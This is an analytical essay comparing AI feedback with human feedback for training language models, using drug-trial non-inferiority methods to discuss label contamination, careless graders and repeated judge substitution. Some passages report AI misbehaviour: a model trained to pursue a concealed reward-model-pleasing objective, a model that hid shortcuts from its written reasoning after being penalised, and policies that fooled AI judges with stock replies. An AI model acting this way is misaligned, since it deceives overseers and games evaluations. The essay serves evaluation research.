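Lee and colleagues tried the simplest mixture, training a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together, and found no benefit. The resulting model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with the human-feedback model. This may be because the AI judge labelled only pairs that people had already labelled, which adds little information. The researchers suggest that it might work better to collect far more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI feedback first and then refine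 the model with human feedback.

Xu and colleagues instead send people only the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. Most of the labels are right, so the reward model mainly learns the patterns behind the correct ones. A label is therefore suspect if the reward model's scores contradict it or barely support it. People label a batch of the suspect pairs, and the researchers train a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out the doubtful AI ones. They then repeat the process.

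With human labels for only 6% to 7% of the pairs, this produced models that beat the baseline 58.1% of the time on conversations and 62.3% on summaries. Both win rates were higher than with the full set of cleaned human labels. Choosing the same number of pairs for human labelling at random gave win rates of 52.5% and 59.8%. Without any human labels, the reward model's accuracy on conversations stayed at about 75% after five rounds of the process, while with them it reached 88%.

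These figures probably overstate how well the method works, though. The experiment took its human labels from the cleaned dataset instead of collecting new ones, and in that dataset, labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions had already been flipped. Labels edited to match one reward model are likely to be unusually easy for another to reproduce. Real annotators would also make more mistakes on the pairs this method sends them, because those pairs are disproportionately difficult.

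Another approach uses a small set of human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO, in which training reduces a quantity called the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the labels. They start with a large set of pairs that have only AI labels and a small set that has both kinds. The corrected loss is

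(loss on AI labels, large set) − [(loss on AI labels, small set) − (loss on human labels, small set)].

Suppose the AI judge favors long answers more than people do. The part in square brackets measures how much more the AI labels reward length than the human labels do in the small set, and subtracting it removes that extra reward from the large set. If the answers in the two sets came from different models, the method also gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble the AI-labelled ones.

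Pooling a few thousand human labels with tens of thousands of biased ones dilutes the bias only slightly. Xia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with the corrected method approaches the best available model as both sets of labels grow. The method needs fewer human labels when the AI judge disagrees with people less often, but it still needs some. In their error bound, halving the rate of disagreement reduces the part of the error that depends on it as much as doubling the number of human labels does.

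Their experiments test the correction on deliberately biased judges. For summaries, they altered a small Qwen3 model to favor longer answers, so that it agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. When 20% of the pairs had target labels and the rest had the biased model's labels, ordinary DPO produced summaries that beat reference summaries 71.8% of the time. The correction raised this to 74.6%, but training on target labels throughout gave 81.6%. The baseline's rate was 49.9%, so ordinary DPO on the mixture achieved 69% of the gain from training on target labels throughout, and the corrected version achieved 78%.

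More target labels helped but did not close the gap. The correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% with 5% target labels, and from 72.5% to about 76% with 30%. The remaining shortfall of five points or more is well outside the published intervals of about one point either way, although those intervals cover a single training run. With 20% target labels, the share kept was higher when measured with a second judge not used in training, but at 89% it was still below 90%.

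An AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, provided the target labels for the summaries in place of people. The experiment therefore shows that the correction can partly recover one AI model's preferences from another's biased labels. Human annotators disagree with each other far more than one model disagrees with itself, so the small set would give a noisier estimate of the bias if people labeled it. The correction would then probably need more labels to achieve the same gain.

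## Whether alignment tests can detect a worse model

When a human-feedback model and an AI-feedback model get the same score, they may be equally good, or the test may be unable to separate good models from bad ones. Besides their three main tasks, Lee and colleagues tried Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. After correcting for length, they found that neither human feedback nor AI feedback meaningfully improved on the baseline. A direct comparison of the two might still have come out at 50%, but that tie would not have been evidence that AI feedback is non-inferior, because human feedback had no measurable benefit on this dataset.

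Since 1985, US drug rules have required any study claiming similarity between two drugs to assess whether it could have detected a difference. According to the rule, as quoted by the FDA, similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective."

For some conditions, including depression, insomnia and pain, even well-designed trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The FDA warns that non-inferiority trials for such conditions may be uninformative. Non-inferiority tests comparing AI feedback with human feedback may have the same problem, since the effect of human feedback in recent experiments has ranged from large to negative.

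Assay sensitivity also depends on the size of the difference between the models. When Lee and colleagues read summaries from their two trained models, they noticed that the human-feedback model sometimes invented details, such as an age that the post never gave, while the AI-feedback model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. They then had people rank 70 pairs of summaries blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference. But with 70 comparisons, even a 60% to 40% split would not be significant.

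### Why careless trials favor AI feedback

Carelessness usually makes it harder for researchers to get the result they want in a superiority trial, but easier in a non-inferiority trial. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme case of a trial so badly randomized that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The groups will have similar results however bad the new drug is, so the drug will probably pass.

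Much less mixing can still raise the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that this chance can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10% if 10% of participants cross over to the other arm's treatment.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. If the new drug is worse by exactly the margin, M, and 10% of patients in each arm cross over, each arm gets 90% of its own treatment's effect and 10% of the other's, so the expected difference shrinks to 0.8M. A trial with an 80% chance of passing a truly equal drug has a standard error of about M/2.80. The 0.2M reduction is 0.56 standard errors, which raises the false-pass rate from 2.5% to 8.1%. If the trial is large enough to pass an equal drug 90% of the time, the rate rises to 9.5%. The rate is higher in the larger trial because the confidence interval around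 the biased estimate is narrower and so more likely to fit inside the margin.

The choice of patients can also hide a difference between treatments. Where malaria is common, adults often recover without effective treatment, so a useless drug can seem to work well in adults and then fail in children. Easy prompts can likewise hide a difference between language models. Suppose that raters have no preference on 80% of prompts, because both models answer them well, and prefer the human-feedback model 65% of the time on the harder 20%. The human-feedback model's overall win rate is then 53%, with a 95% interval of 51.6% to 54.4% for 5,000 comparisons. If the non-inferiority margin is five points, the AI-feedback model passes, even though its win rate on the harder prompts is 15 points below parity.

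### Human annotators who use AI

Patients in a drug trial cross over when they take the other arm's drug. The closest counterpart in a trial of AI feedback is a paid annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice as a human label.

Most measurements of crowd workers' AI use come from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used AI to summarize research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for research, and estimated AI use at 27.6% without any countermeasures. That fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract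 as an image that workers couldn't copy. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest indicators admitted using AI.

More recent figures vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted survey responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among the most experienced, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

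The effect on a trial can be worked out in the same way as crossover, except that only the human arm is contaminated. If a share *a* of its labels really come from AI, the expected difference shrinks to (1 − a)M. The chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin is then

Φ(2.80a − 1.96),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the larger trial, 3.24 replaces 2.80. The formula assumes that a model's quality changes in proportion to the share of AI labels, and that the annotators' chatbots judge much as the trial's AI judge does.

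| Share of "human" labels made by AI | Where researchers measured a similar rate of AI use | False passes if the trial passes an equal model 80% of the time | False passes if it passes an equal model 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | Prolific, surveys (upper limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 16% | Prolific, summaries, with a request and an image | 7% | 7% |
| 28% | Prolific, summaries, no countermeasures | 12% | 15% |
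| 46% | Mechanical Turk, summaries (upper estimate) | 25% | 32% |
| 80% | Mechanical Turk, surveys (lower limit) | 61% | 74% |

Rates of AI use could be lower for preference labels, because clicking on an answer is much less work than writing a summary. But choosing carefully between two long answers takes a lot of reading, which a chatbot can also do. A spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes similar cases among contractors on OpenAI projects. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Neither report gives a rate.

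Contaminated preference labels are also harder to spot than contaminated prose. The OpenAI contractors who check other people's work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, but a choice between two answers has no words or punctuation to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) makes the same point about text-based detectors and instead checks whether annotators' labels contain information that can't be predicted from an AI model's answers. This can catch people who simply copy the AI, but it may miss someone who does the work properly and then decides when to cheat.

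A trial can at least make it inconvenient for annotators to copy a chatbot's answers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, prohibited AI use, blocked automated browser agents and excluded labels when participants had selected and copied the text. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use completely. The only convincing check may be to have some annotators work under supervision. Suppose supervised annotators agree with a popular chatbot on 65% of pairs, remote annotators agree with it on 71%, and people who copy it would agree on 95%. About 20% of the remote labels would then come from AI, because (71 − 65)/(95 − 65) is 0.2.

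Discarding labels that annotators are suspected of making with AI can bias the comparison. Medical researchers often run a similar analysis that keeps only patients who followed their assigned treatment. Mo and colleagues describe an arthritis trial in which 37% of patients assigned to a reduced dose stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. Excluding these patients could have made the reduced dose look better, because they were the hardest to treat. Annotators are presumably most tempted to use AI on long or difficult pairs. If researchers remove those labels, the human arm keeps mostly easy pairs, on which people and AI judges would have agreed anyway.

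Not all AI assistance is cheating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a set of reward models, found that annotators deliberately given AI tools produced more reliable labels than people working alone. A developer whose contractors already rely on AI might also reasonably test what happens if AI feedback replaces their current work. That trial would help the developer decide whether to keep paying them. But if AI feedback tied with labels that were already partly produced by AI, the trial would not show what is lost when human judgment is removed.

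### Careless graders

The people who grade the finished models can also weaken a trial. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either choose at random without paying attention or deliberately pick the worst output.

Random grading pulls every win rate towards 50%. Suppose attentive raters would prefer the human-feedback model 56% of the time, which is outside a five-point margin. If 40% of the ratings are random, the expected win rate falls to 53.6%. With 10,000 comparisons, the AI-feedback model would then pass the test about 80% of the time. Deliberately reversing 20% of the ratings would have the same effect, because each reversed rating also cancels an honest one.

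Researchers can estimate the share of random ratings by mixing in comparisons with an obvious right answer, such as a good reply against a reply to a different prompt. Graders who choose at random still get half of these right, so if the group as a whole gets 80% right, about 40% of its ratings are effectively random.

Asking graders to explain their choices is probably not a sufficient safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Many of their justifications praised features of the rejected answer and were no shorter than justifications for their real choices.

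Removing unreliable graders may help, but it can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Evaluators therefore have to set the rule for excluding graders before anyone sees which model it favors.

### What automatic benchmarks miss

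Using AI judges avoids the problem of bored contractors but introduces others. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. The reply contained no useful information but was designed to confuse the AI judge. On three benchmarks popular at the time, the null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% (AlpacaEval 2.0), 83.0 out of 100 (Arena-Hard-Auto) and 9.55 out of 10 (MT-Bench).

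Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact reply, but reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well and can find simpler tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model learned to write little more than a stock opening phrase, which the judge often accepted as a correct solution. Stronger judges have since replaced those that Zheng and colleagues fooled, so the old scores don't show how vulnerable a current benchmark is. Anyone using an AI judge as a grader can easily test its vulnerability by submitting useless replies and checking that they score badly.

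Subtler biases matter more for comparing two competent models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete tests of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. The judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. If AI feedback made a model less accurate but kept its polished style, such a judge could easily rate it equal to a model trained on human feedback. Some leaderboards now correct for length and formatting, which should help. But they can correct only for the features they include, and confidence and flattery are harder to measure than length.

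Safety benchmarks can also fail because a higher score may reflect little more than a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined models' results on standard capability tests into one score and found that many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. The models it studied are now several generations old, and the correlation for any particular benchmark may have changed.

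The problem is particularly bad for a trial of AI feedback. Both arms start from the same baseline model, so their general capability will be nearly the same whatever labels they learn from. A benchmark that mostly measures capability will therefore give them similar scores even if one set of labels is much worse. These benchmarks looked responsive when researchers compared many different models because their scores correlated with capability, but that same correlation would make them nearly useless for comparing the two arms.

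Benchmarks for reward models take less compute than a full trial because they don't require training a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers. Its scores predicted how well a reward model chose among answers a language model had already written, but they were less good at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could still do badly there if it came from a different model family than the model being trained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported large gains on reward-model benchmarks soon afterwards, but higher scores don't make the benchmarks better at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. A tie between reward models trained on human and AI labels is therefore a reason to run a full trial, but can't replace one.

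Training can improve a model's score on a test without a matching improvement in its behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to reduce misbehavior in older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases similar to a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. If AI labels covered situations resembling the test and human labels didn't, the model trained on AI labels could score better without being any safer in other situations.

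*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A grader who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the benefit, and the model would have looked better the more effectively training hid the behavior.

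### A baseline arm and a sham arm

Adding a placebo as a third arm gives the most direct evidence of assay sensitivity. According to the EMA draft, researchers can then assess sensitivity directly by comparing the established drug with the placebo. The established drug should outperform the placebo by roughly as much as it did in earlier trials.

A trial of AI feedback can use the baseline model as a placebo without harming anyone, so researchers should first compare human feedback with the baseline. If human feedback doesn't produce better results than the baseline, the trial has failed, even if human and AI feedback tie.

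A baseline arm also gives some protection against careless graders. Suppose human feedback leads the baseline by 25 points and AI feedback leads it by 20, so AI feedback keeps 80% of the effect. If 40% of ratings are random, the leads shrink to 15 and 12 points, which is still 80%. Random grading therefore doesn't bias a margin defined as a share of the effect measured in the same trial, though it makes the estimate less precise. It does make a fixed five-point margin easier to meet, because the gap between the two arms shrinks from five points to three. Neither margin helps with contaminated human labels, which bring the human arm closer to the AI arm without moving the baseline.

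The untuned baseline is an imperfect placebo because preference training can change a model's style even when the labels contain no information. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference labels after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. Swapping half of the pairs turns the labels into pure noise, but the reward model trained on them favored longer answers more strongly than the one trained on the original labels. The correlation between score and length was 0.39 with the noise labels and 0.16 with the originals.

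A language model trained with that reward model might write longer answers and beat the baseline with raters who prefer them. Medical researchers sometimes control for the experience of treatment with a sham procedure, such as an incision without the operation. A model trained on pure-noise labels would be a similar control. If a model trained on human feedback beats the baseline but not the noise-trained model, little of its apparent improvement comes from human judgment.

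### Arms with graded label noise

If human feedback beats the baseline, that shows only that the trial can detect the whole effect of human feedback. Detecting the loss of a small part of that effect takes far more comparisons. If human feedback beats the baseline 75% of the time, about 30 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI feedback keeps 90% of that effect, human feedback wins only 52.7% of direct comparisons between the two, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 2,700 comparisons.

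More comparisons won't help if the graders or prompts are insensitive to small losses. Researchers can check for this by deliberately making the human labels slightly worse and seeing whether the test detects a difference in the resulting models. The FDA already accepts a similar design, the dose-response trial, in which patients on a higher dose should do better than patients on a lower one. Here, researchers would train extra copies of the human-feedback model after swapping, for example, 10%, 20% and 30% of the preference labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels reduces their average lead over chance by a fifth, because swapping a correct label removes a right answer and adds a wrong one.

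Graders would then compare these models blind with the unaltered human-feedback model, in the same batch as the AI-feedback comparisons. If they could not distinguish the 30% model from the original, a tie between the AI-feedback model and the original would be very weak evidence of non-inferiority. If they detected the 20% model but not the 10% one, we would know roughly how much damage the trial could detect. Ideally, at least one noisy model would be worse than the original by about M2, the largest acceptable loss, and the trial would find the difference statistically significant.

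Wu's experiments suggest that common checks would be poor at detecting a worse model. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved with 16% of labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped in one with 2 billion.

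Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the undamaged reward model. The benefit shrank as the noise increased and disappeared at 50%. But every damaged reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. (No person graded the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage users would notice.)

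A real accident supports the same conclusion. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4 ratings, went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. When the maintainers corrected the ratings, the preferred answer changed in nearly half the examples. Many people were training models on the data, but someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand.

Random swaps may be too gentle a test, because AI judges probably make most of their mistakes on closely matched pairs. In Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest. The smaller reward model changed which answer it preferred in 40% of cases after the first kind of swap and 23% after the second. At least one noisy arm should therefore concentrate its errors on closely matched pairs.

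### Models with planted flaws

Noise arms test whether a trial can detect a general loss of quality. They provide little evidence about whether it can detect one specific bad habit, which may be the more likely result of replacing people with a consistent but biased judge. To test this, researchers can train a model with a known flaw and see whether people who don't know about the flaw can find it.

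In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this aim. This is close to the fault one would fear from AI feedback. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

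Raters in an ordinary preference trial are in an even worse position to find a hidden aim than the fourth team, since they see only single answers and aren't looking for one. A 50% win rate with such raters is therefore very weak evidence against this type of flaw. A trial meant to rule out such a flaw needs a proper audit of each arm, and the auditors should receive the planted-flaw model along with the others, without being told which is which.

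Such audits also allow researchers to estimate a detection rate. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another system combined the findings of many investigations. Current agents may do much better. The detection rate determines how much a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw. If there is a 20% chance that an AI-feedback model has a flaw like this one, a clean audit by a method that finds 42% of such flaws lowers the chance only to about 13%. A clean audit by a method that finds 95% of them would lower it to about 1%.

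For rare harms, the planted flaw should be rare too. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one suitable prompt in a thousand, graders need about 3,000 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. A harm test with 300 prompts would miss the flaw about three-quarters of the time, so zero dangerous answers in both arms would be weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

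Researchers can plant only the flaws they have thought of, so a test that reliably catches flattery may still miss a flaw that nobody expected from AI labels. If a separate team chooses the flaws and keeps them secret from the test designers, it is harder to tailor a test to them. Each noisy or flawed model also requires another training run, or several if the researchers want to measure variation between runs. For a large model, that could cost far more than the labels, so developers will be tempted to check sensitivity only on small ones. That is better than not checking, but a flaw that is easy to find in a small model may be much harder to find in one capable enough to hide it.

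## What happens when substitution is repeated

A developer that replaces human labels with an AI judge will eventually want to replace that judge with a newer one. If the developer tests each new judge only against the previous one, the losses that each test permits can add up quickly, a risk known as biocreep.

### How acceptable losses add up

Suppose each replacement must keep at least 90% of the effect of the labels it replaces. Two successive replacements can then leave as little as 81% of the original effect of human feedback, and seven can leave 48% (0.9⁷). If each replacement had to keep only 50%, as in the FDA's convention, three could leave 12.5%.

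No single step would look alarming. If human feedback beats the baseline 75% of the time, the first AI-feedback model could win as little as 47.3% of its comparisons with the human-feedback model. The seventh could win as little as 48.5% against the sixth, because the advantage over the baseline would already have shrunk. But in this worst case, the seventh would win only 36% against the original human-feedback model.

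A margin fixed in percentage points permits more total loss over repeated substitutions, because the loss allowed at each step doesn't shrink with the effect. The table compares the 90% rule with the five-point margin from earlier examples, which lets each model win as little as 45% of comparisons with the one before it. Both win-rate columns use the Bradley-Terry conversion.

| Replacements | Effect left under the 90% rule | Win rate over the baseline, 90% rule | Win rate over the baseline, five-point margin |
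|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 90% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 52% |
| 6 | 53% | 64% | 47% |
| 7 | 48% | 63% | 42% |

Under the five-point margin, raters could prefer the baseline by the sixth replacement, although every model had passed its test.

These are worst cases. A well-run trial passes a model exactly at the margin only 2.5% of the time, so seven such passes in a row would practically never happen by chance. A more realistic danger is a series of models that each lose about half of what the margin allows. A trial big enough to pass an equal model 90% of the time would pass each of these models 37% of the time, and all seven in a row less than once in a thousand. With four times as many comparisons, it would pass each one 90% of the time and all seven nearly half the time, leaving the last model with about 70% of the original effect. Extra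 comparisons reduce the influence of chance, but they also make it easier for slightly worse models to pass. Developers of language models can easily afford trials that large.

Flaws in the trials add to the problem. Mo and colleagues point out that when crossover between arms lets an inferior treatment become the standard, the next trial compares its new treatment against a weaker standard.

A fixed comparator prevents the compounding. If every new judge must keep 90% of the effect of human feedback itself, the seventh has to meet the same standard as the first. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office that they would most likely keep using the original control in later drug trials unless the newer drug had proved superior to it (*New Drug Approval*, 2010). Lev, Borovoi and colleagues recommend something close to this for migraine drugs, where several similar products now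 compete (*A victim of its own progress*, 2026). They would base each margin at least partly on the reference drug's own placebo-controlled trials, not just on its result in a later head-to-head comparison.

### Whether biocreep happens in medicine

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) is the most detailed study of when biocreep occurs. It simulated series of ten non-inferiority trials. At the start of each series, patients on placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the standard drug. In each trial, a new drug had to keep half of the current standard's effect. A drug that passed became the new standard if its estimated effect was also higher than the current standard's. The researchers ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings and called a drug ineffective if the rate on placebo was 1.10 times the rate on the drug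 or less.

Biocreep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. When new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the first, at most 0.6% of series led to approval of an ineffective one. When they were much weaker on average, the figure reached 6%.

Approval of an ineffective drug was more common when the constancy assumption failed. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from 95% to 45%, as might happen if people who were helped by existing drugs stopped volunteering for trials. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of series. Larger trials helped less than before, lowering the worst figure only to about 10%.

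A chain of AI judges is most like the setting in which new drugs resembled the current standard but were slightly weaker on average. When the share of responsive patients also fell, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of series. This happened in no series when the average effectiveness of new drugs stayed constant.

In the setting Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the first ineffective drug in a failed series typically appeared in the ninth of the eleven trials. The failed series also tended to begin with a lucky result, with estimates of the first drug's effect about 19% higher (on a log scale) than in the other series. An inflated M1 at the start makes every later test easier to pass, which is another reason not to take M1 for human feedback from one favorable study.

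In these simulations, a drug fails only if it has almost no effect. In one mid-range setting, about 95% of approved drugs kept at least half of the first drug's effect. AI feedback needs to keep much more than half of human feedback's effect to replace it, so the risk of an unacceptable result must be higher than the risk of a useless one.

There is less evidence from real trials. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected 174 non-inferiority trials, 112 from four leading medical journals and 62 from trial registers. They simulated each trial 10,000 times with its real sample size and margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution. For the median trial, the new treatment was truly worse than the control in 56% of the simulations it passed.

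That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it assumes that 69% of new treatments are worse than the control before anyone tests them, counting even a trivial deficit as worse. When the researchers assumed that only half are worse, the average fell to 36%. They acknowledge that this assumption may be more realistic, because two reviews of actual results found an average difference close to zero. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, an earlier conference abstract by the same pair (Beryl and Vach, 2011), reported a positive average effect in registered trials and concluded that biocreep "is not imminent, at least on average."

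*GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (Karst, 2010) reports that GAO also found "no evidence of biocreep" when it examined 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials. But GAO looked at how the trials were designed, including whether their controls were suitable. It could not measure how the drugs would have done against a placebo, and it explains that without a placebo group nobody can determine whether biocreep has occurred.

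So the danger is probably overstated for medicine as a whole, where new treatments are about as likely to be better as worse and regulators pay attention to the choice of control. It is more plausible for products that manufacturers revise often. Leening and Mahmoud worry about coronary stents and heart valves, because companies may test each generation only against the one before. The new devices often offered patients no clear advantage, yet many of the trials used margins that allowed complications to rise by more than half. AI judges are more like stents than antibiotics in this respect, because new versions appear constantly and no regulator requires a comparison with the original.

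### How one judge's errors reach the next

An AI judge can pick up the faults of the judge it replaces, whereas a new drug doesn't normally pick up the faults of the old one. People first label answers to train an assistant. That assistant, or a closely related model, then labels answers to train the next model, which learns its preferences and may become a judge in turn. A non-inferiority margin allows some new error at each step, and training also passes on the old errors.

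A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each judge reproduces a share r of the previous judge's bias towards long answers and adds one unit of bias of its own:

next bias = r × previous bias + 1.

If r is 0, the bias stays at 1. If r is 0.8, it goes from 1 to 1.8, then 2.44, and eventually levels off at 1/(1 − r), or 5. If r is 1, it grows by one unit per generation without limit. In all cases, each judge differs from its predecessor by at most one unit, so a developer who made only that comparison would never see a large change.

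Several developers have described parts of this chain. In Constitutional AI, one version of the judge was an assistant trained on human feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the previous generation, to score some of the new model's answers against reference answers. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude helps create training data for future versions of itself, including rankings of possible responses.

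But human judgment also enters these chains. For tasks without a reference answer, Qwen3's developers used a reward model trained on human preference data. Meta collected new human annotations in each of the six rounds of preference training described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model ranked its own answers, but its developers kept updating it as a judge on tasks with checkable solutions. In the simple model, each of these practices should lower r, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. None of these accounts appears to compare the final model with one trained on human labels alone.

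### Experiments with repeated rounds

In the best-known early experiment, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a model improved by repeatedly training on its own feedback. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta started with Llama 2 70B and a few thousand human-written or human-ranked examples. The model wrote several answers to each new prompt, scored them itself, and then trained on the best and worst of them with DPO. The improved model then repeated the process. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its judgments also agreed with human rankings slightly more often, rising from 78.7% to 81.7%.

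The rise in agreement is direct evidence that a judge can improve while learning from its own labels. The win rates are harder to interpret, because the average answer more than doubled in length and an AI judge graded the answers. Results from three versions of a model that is now very old also can't show whether improvement would continue.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated training in which a fixed "gold" reward model, instead of people, provided the preference labels. The researchers treated its scores as true quality. In each round, they trained a new reward model on those labels and optimized the language model against it. Quality rose, but by less each time. Over-optimization, in which the trained reward model's scores go up while true quality goes down, also became milder. Restarting from the original language model each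 round was safest, whereas models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

This result is encouraging about repetition, but the same gold model supplied the labels in every round, so the experiment is closer to a test of the fixed comparator than of biocreep. The outcome could be very different if each round's reward model supplied the labels for the next.

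In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation only on text from the one before. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation. It would probably also be smaller with preference labels, because these models learned from generated text with no judge to filter out bad examples. The loss of rare content is still worrying, because repeated AI labeling may most easily lose minorities' judgments and judgments about unusual harms.

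Other experiments examine how faults pass between models but don't measure whether overall quality changes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers written by larger ones, then used the larger models as judges. The judges tended to favor the models trained on their answers. The bias was large for some pairs of judges and close to zero for others, and it also appeared when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the training data. The judges were poor at recognizing answers from the models they had helped train, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar wouldn't be a reliable check.

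Preference leakage could disguise biocreep. If a model is trained on one judge's labels and then graded by a related judge, it may score well because it shares the judges' preferences. Scores could rise every generation while people's opinion of the answers stayed the same or fell. The people or models that grade the trained models should therefore have no connection with the ones that labelled the training data.

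A model can also inherit traits that are invisible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

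The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A developer that pretrains each generation from scratch may therefore be fairly safe from it, but one that trains a judge and an assistant from the same base may not be. The number sequences also carried much more information than preference labels do, since a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. Even so, checking AI labels for obvious bias can't rule out that they transmit something unwanted.

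### Whether better judges reverse the drift

Biocreep happens when each replacement is slightly worse than the one before, but AI models have been improving very quickly. A new judge can catch factual errors and faulty code that the previous one missed, and a model trained on its labels may become an even better judge. If so, repeated substitution could eventually produce feedback much better than human feedback.

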